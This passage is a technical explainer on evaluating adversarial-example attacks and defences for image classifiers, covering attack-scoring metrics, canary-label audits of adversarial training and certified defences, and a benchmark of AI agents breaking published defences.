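For example, suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the smallest known changes are 2, 4 and 6, in units of 1/255. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 6, and the area under the best curve is the average of the three changes, which is 4. If an attack finds changes of 3, 4 and 8, the area under its curve is (3 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4.33, because the curve stops at 6 and the 8 therefore counts as 6. The attack's score is (6 − 4.33)/(6 − 4) = 0.83.

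The whole loss comes from the first image. The attack also did badly on the third, but that added nothing to the loss, since even the best attack needed the full ε₀ there. The score therefore gives more weight to mistakes on fragile images than to mistakes on robust ones.

The ranking uses scores averaged over five CIFAR-10 models or four ImageNet models. The table gives the best and lowest scores that Cinà and colleagues list in three norms on CIFAR-10. ART and Foolbox are software libraries.

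| Norm | Best attack | Score | Lowest-scoring attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | Auto-PGD, ART version | 25.6% |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | Iterative gradient method, ART version | 22.6% |
| L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD | 97.6% | Brendel and Bethge's attack, Foolbox version | 32.0% |

The σ-zero attack scored 98.4% in the L0 norm. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so combining several gives a better test. Nearly all of the best attacks rescale the gradient, as DDN does, and none of them uses a fixed step size.

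The Foolbox attack at the bottom of the L∞ list found an adversarial example for only 42.9% of images, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. It therefore fails the most basic check, and a tester who relied on it would judge almost any model robust.

Some of the low scores come from default settings. ART's Auto-PGD starts from five random points instead of one, so it runs out of queries before it can explore smaller budgets. On ImageNet in L∞, the original Auto-PGD code, which uses cross-entropy by default, scored 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, which uses the DLR loss, scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. Many implementations return the last image they tried even if an earlier one was better. In a later summary, Cinà and colleagues advise testers to check an attack's code before trusting its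 results.

A high score is not conclusive, because the best curve comes from the attacks themselves. If they all miss the same adversarial examples, the score doesn't reflect those misses.

### Auditing with planted labels

Jung and Szyller borrowed another way of testing from research on privacy, where auditors add unusual records, called canaries, to a model's training data and see what they can learn about them afterwards. Their canaries are training images with deliberately wrong labels:

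1. Choose a small share of the training images and give each one the wrong label that a reference model finds most plausible.
2. Train the defended model as usual.
3. Keep only the canaries for which the model has learned the wrong label.
4. Use PGD to search for a change within the budget that brings back the original label.

They choose images that should lie near a boundary between classes. For each one, they calculate

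m − ε·‖∇m‖₁,

where m is the correct label's lead in logits over the runner-up and ‖∇m‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes of that lead. This estimates how much of the lead an L∞ attacker could leave standing, and they pick the images with the lowest values. For the two-pixel model, the lead is 1 and the slopes add up to 3, so the estimate is 0.1 at ε = 0.3 and −0.05 at ε = 0.35.

The table shows results for three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with canaries making up 1% of the training set. The "ordinary attack" column gives the success rate of a targeted attack on images that the model classifies correctly.

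| Training | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

For the PGD-trained network, half the usual budget restored 61.13% of the learned canaries. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss systematic failures, and that models with similar robust accuracy can differ greatly in their worst cases.

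The first conclusion goes further than the evidence. Restoring a canary makes the model correctly label an image it had learned to mislabel, so the altered image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Pushing a model back towards a label that fits the image is also easier than pushing it away from one. Even with randomly chosen images and random wrong labels, the search restored 52.27% of the canaries that a TRADES network had learned, while the ordinary attack succeeded on 38.78% of normal images. Most of the difference between canaries and normal images may therefore come from the wrong labels.

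The differences between the defences are also hard to interpret, because the last column counts only learned canaries and TRADES learned far more of them. The search restored about 61% of all planted canaries for PGD training, 71% for MART and 63% for TRADES, so TRADES is close to PGD training on this measure.

The audit is easier to interpret for certified defences, because one counterexample would refute a certificate. Jung and Szyller tested randomised smoothing and CROWN-IBP. Randomised smoothing certifies an L2 radius by classifying many noisy copies of an image. CROWN-IBP, which is related to interval bound propagation, certifies an L∞ radius.

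| Defence | Average certified radius, ordinary images | Average certified radius, canaries | Canaries restored within the test budget | Canaries restored within their certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 0.449 | 0.061 | 26.92% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.0459 | 0.0090 | 31.71% | 0% |

No certificate failed. A certified defence should give small or zero radii near a decision boundary, and the canaries had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images. About 4.6% of the canaries for CROWN-IBP had a radius of zero, so they had no robustness guarantee.

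Jung and Szyller also tried moving the canaries closer to the boundary and retraining the model. After two rounds, the share restored rose from 64.29% to 73.81% for TRADES and from 26.92% to 41.75% for randomised smoothing, but the models learned fewer of the false labels.

### Handing the work to AI agents

Testing defences properly takes a lot of labour. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences in their 2018 study as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues also estimated in 2019 that ten papers proposed defences for every one that retested them. Defences need retesting beyond image classifiers too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that fixed tests had overrated twelve defences for language models.

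*AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI can break defences in place of people. In early 2025, the model that broke the most research defences (21%) broke only 54% of the benchmark's tidy exercises, while the best-designed agent broke a much larger share of the exercises. Success on the exercises is therefore a poor guide to success on real defences. Today's agents could probably break more of both.

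Agents suit this task because their successes are easy to verify. Anyone can run the defended model on the images an agent produces and measure how far each one is from the original. A separate check like this would have caught the error in the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere", which changed images by more than the budget allowed. An agent's failure is harder to interpret, because the defence may be robust or the agent may have written a poor attack. A tester would have to check that attack as thoroughly as one written by a person.
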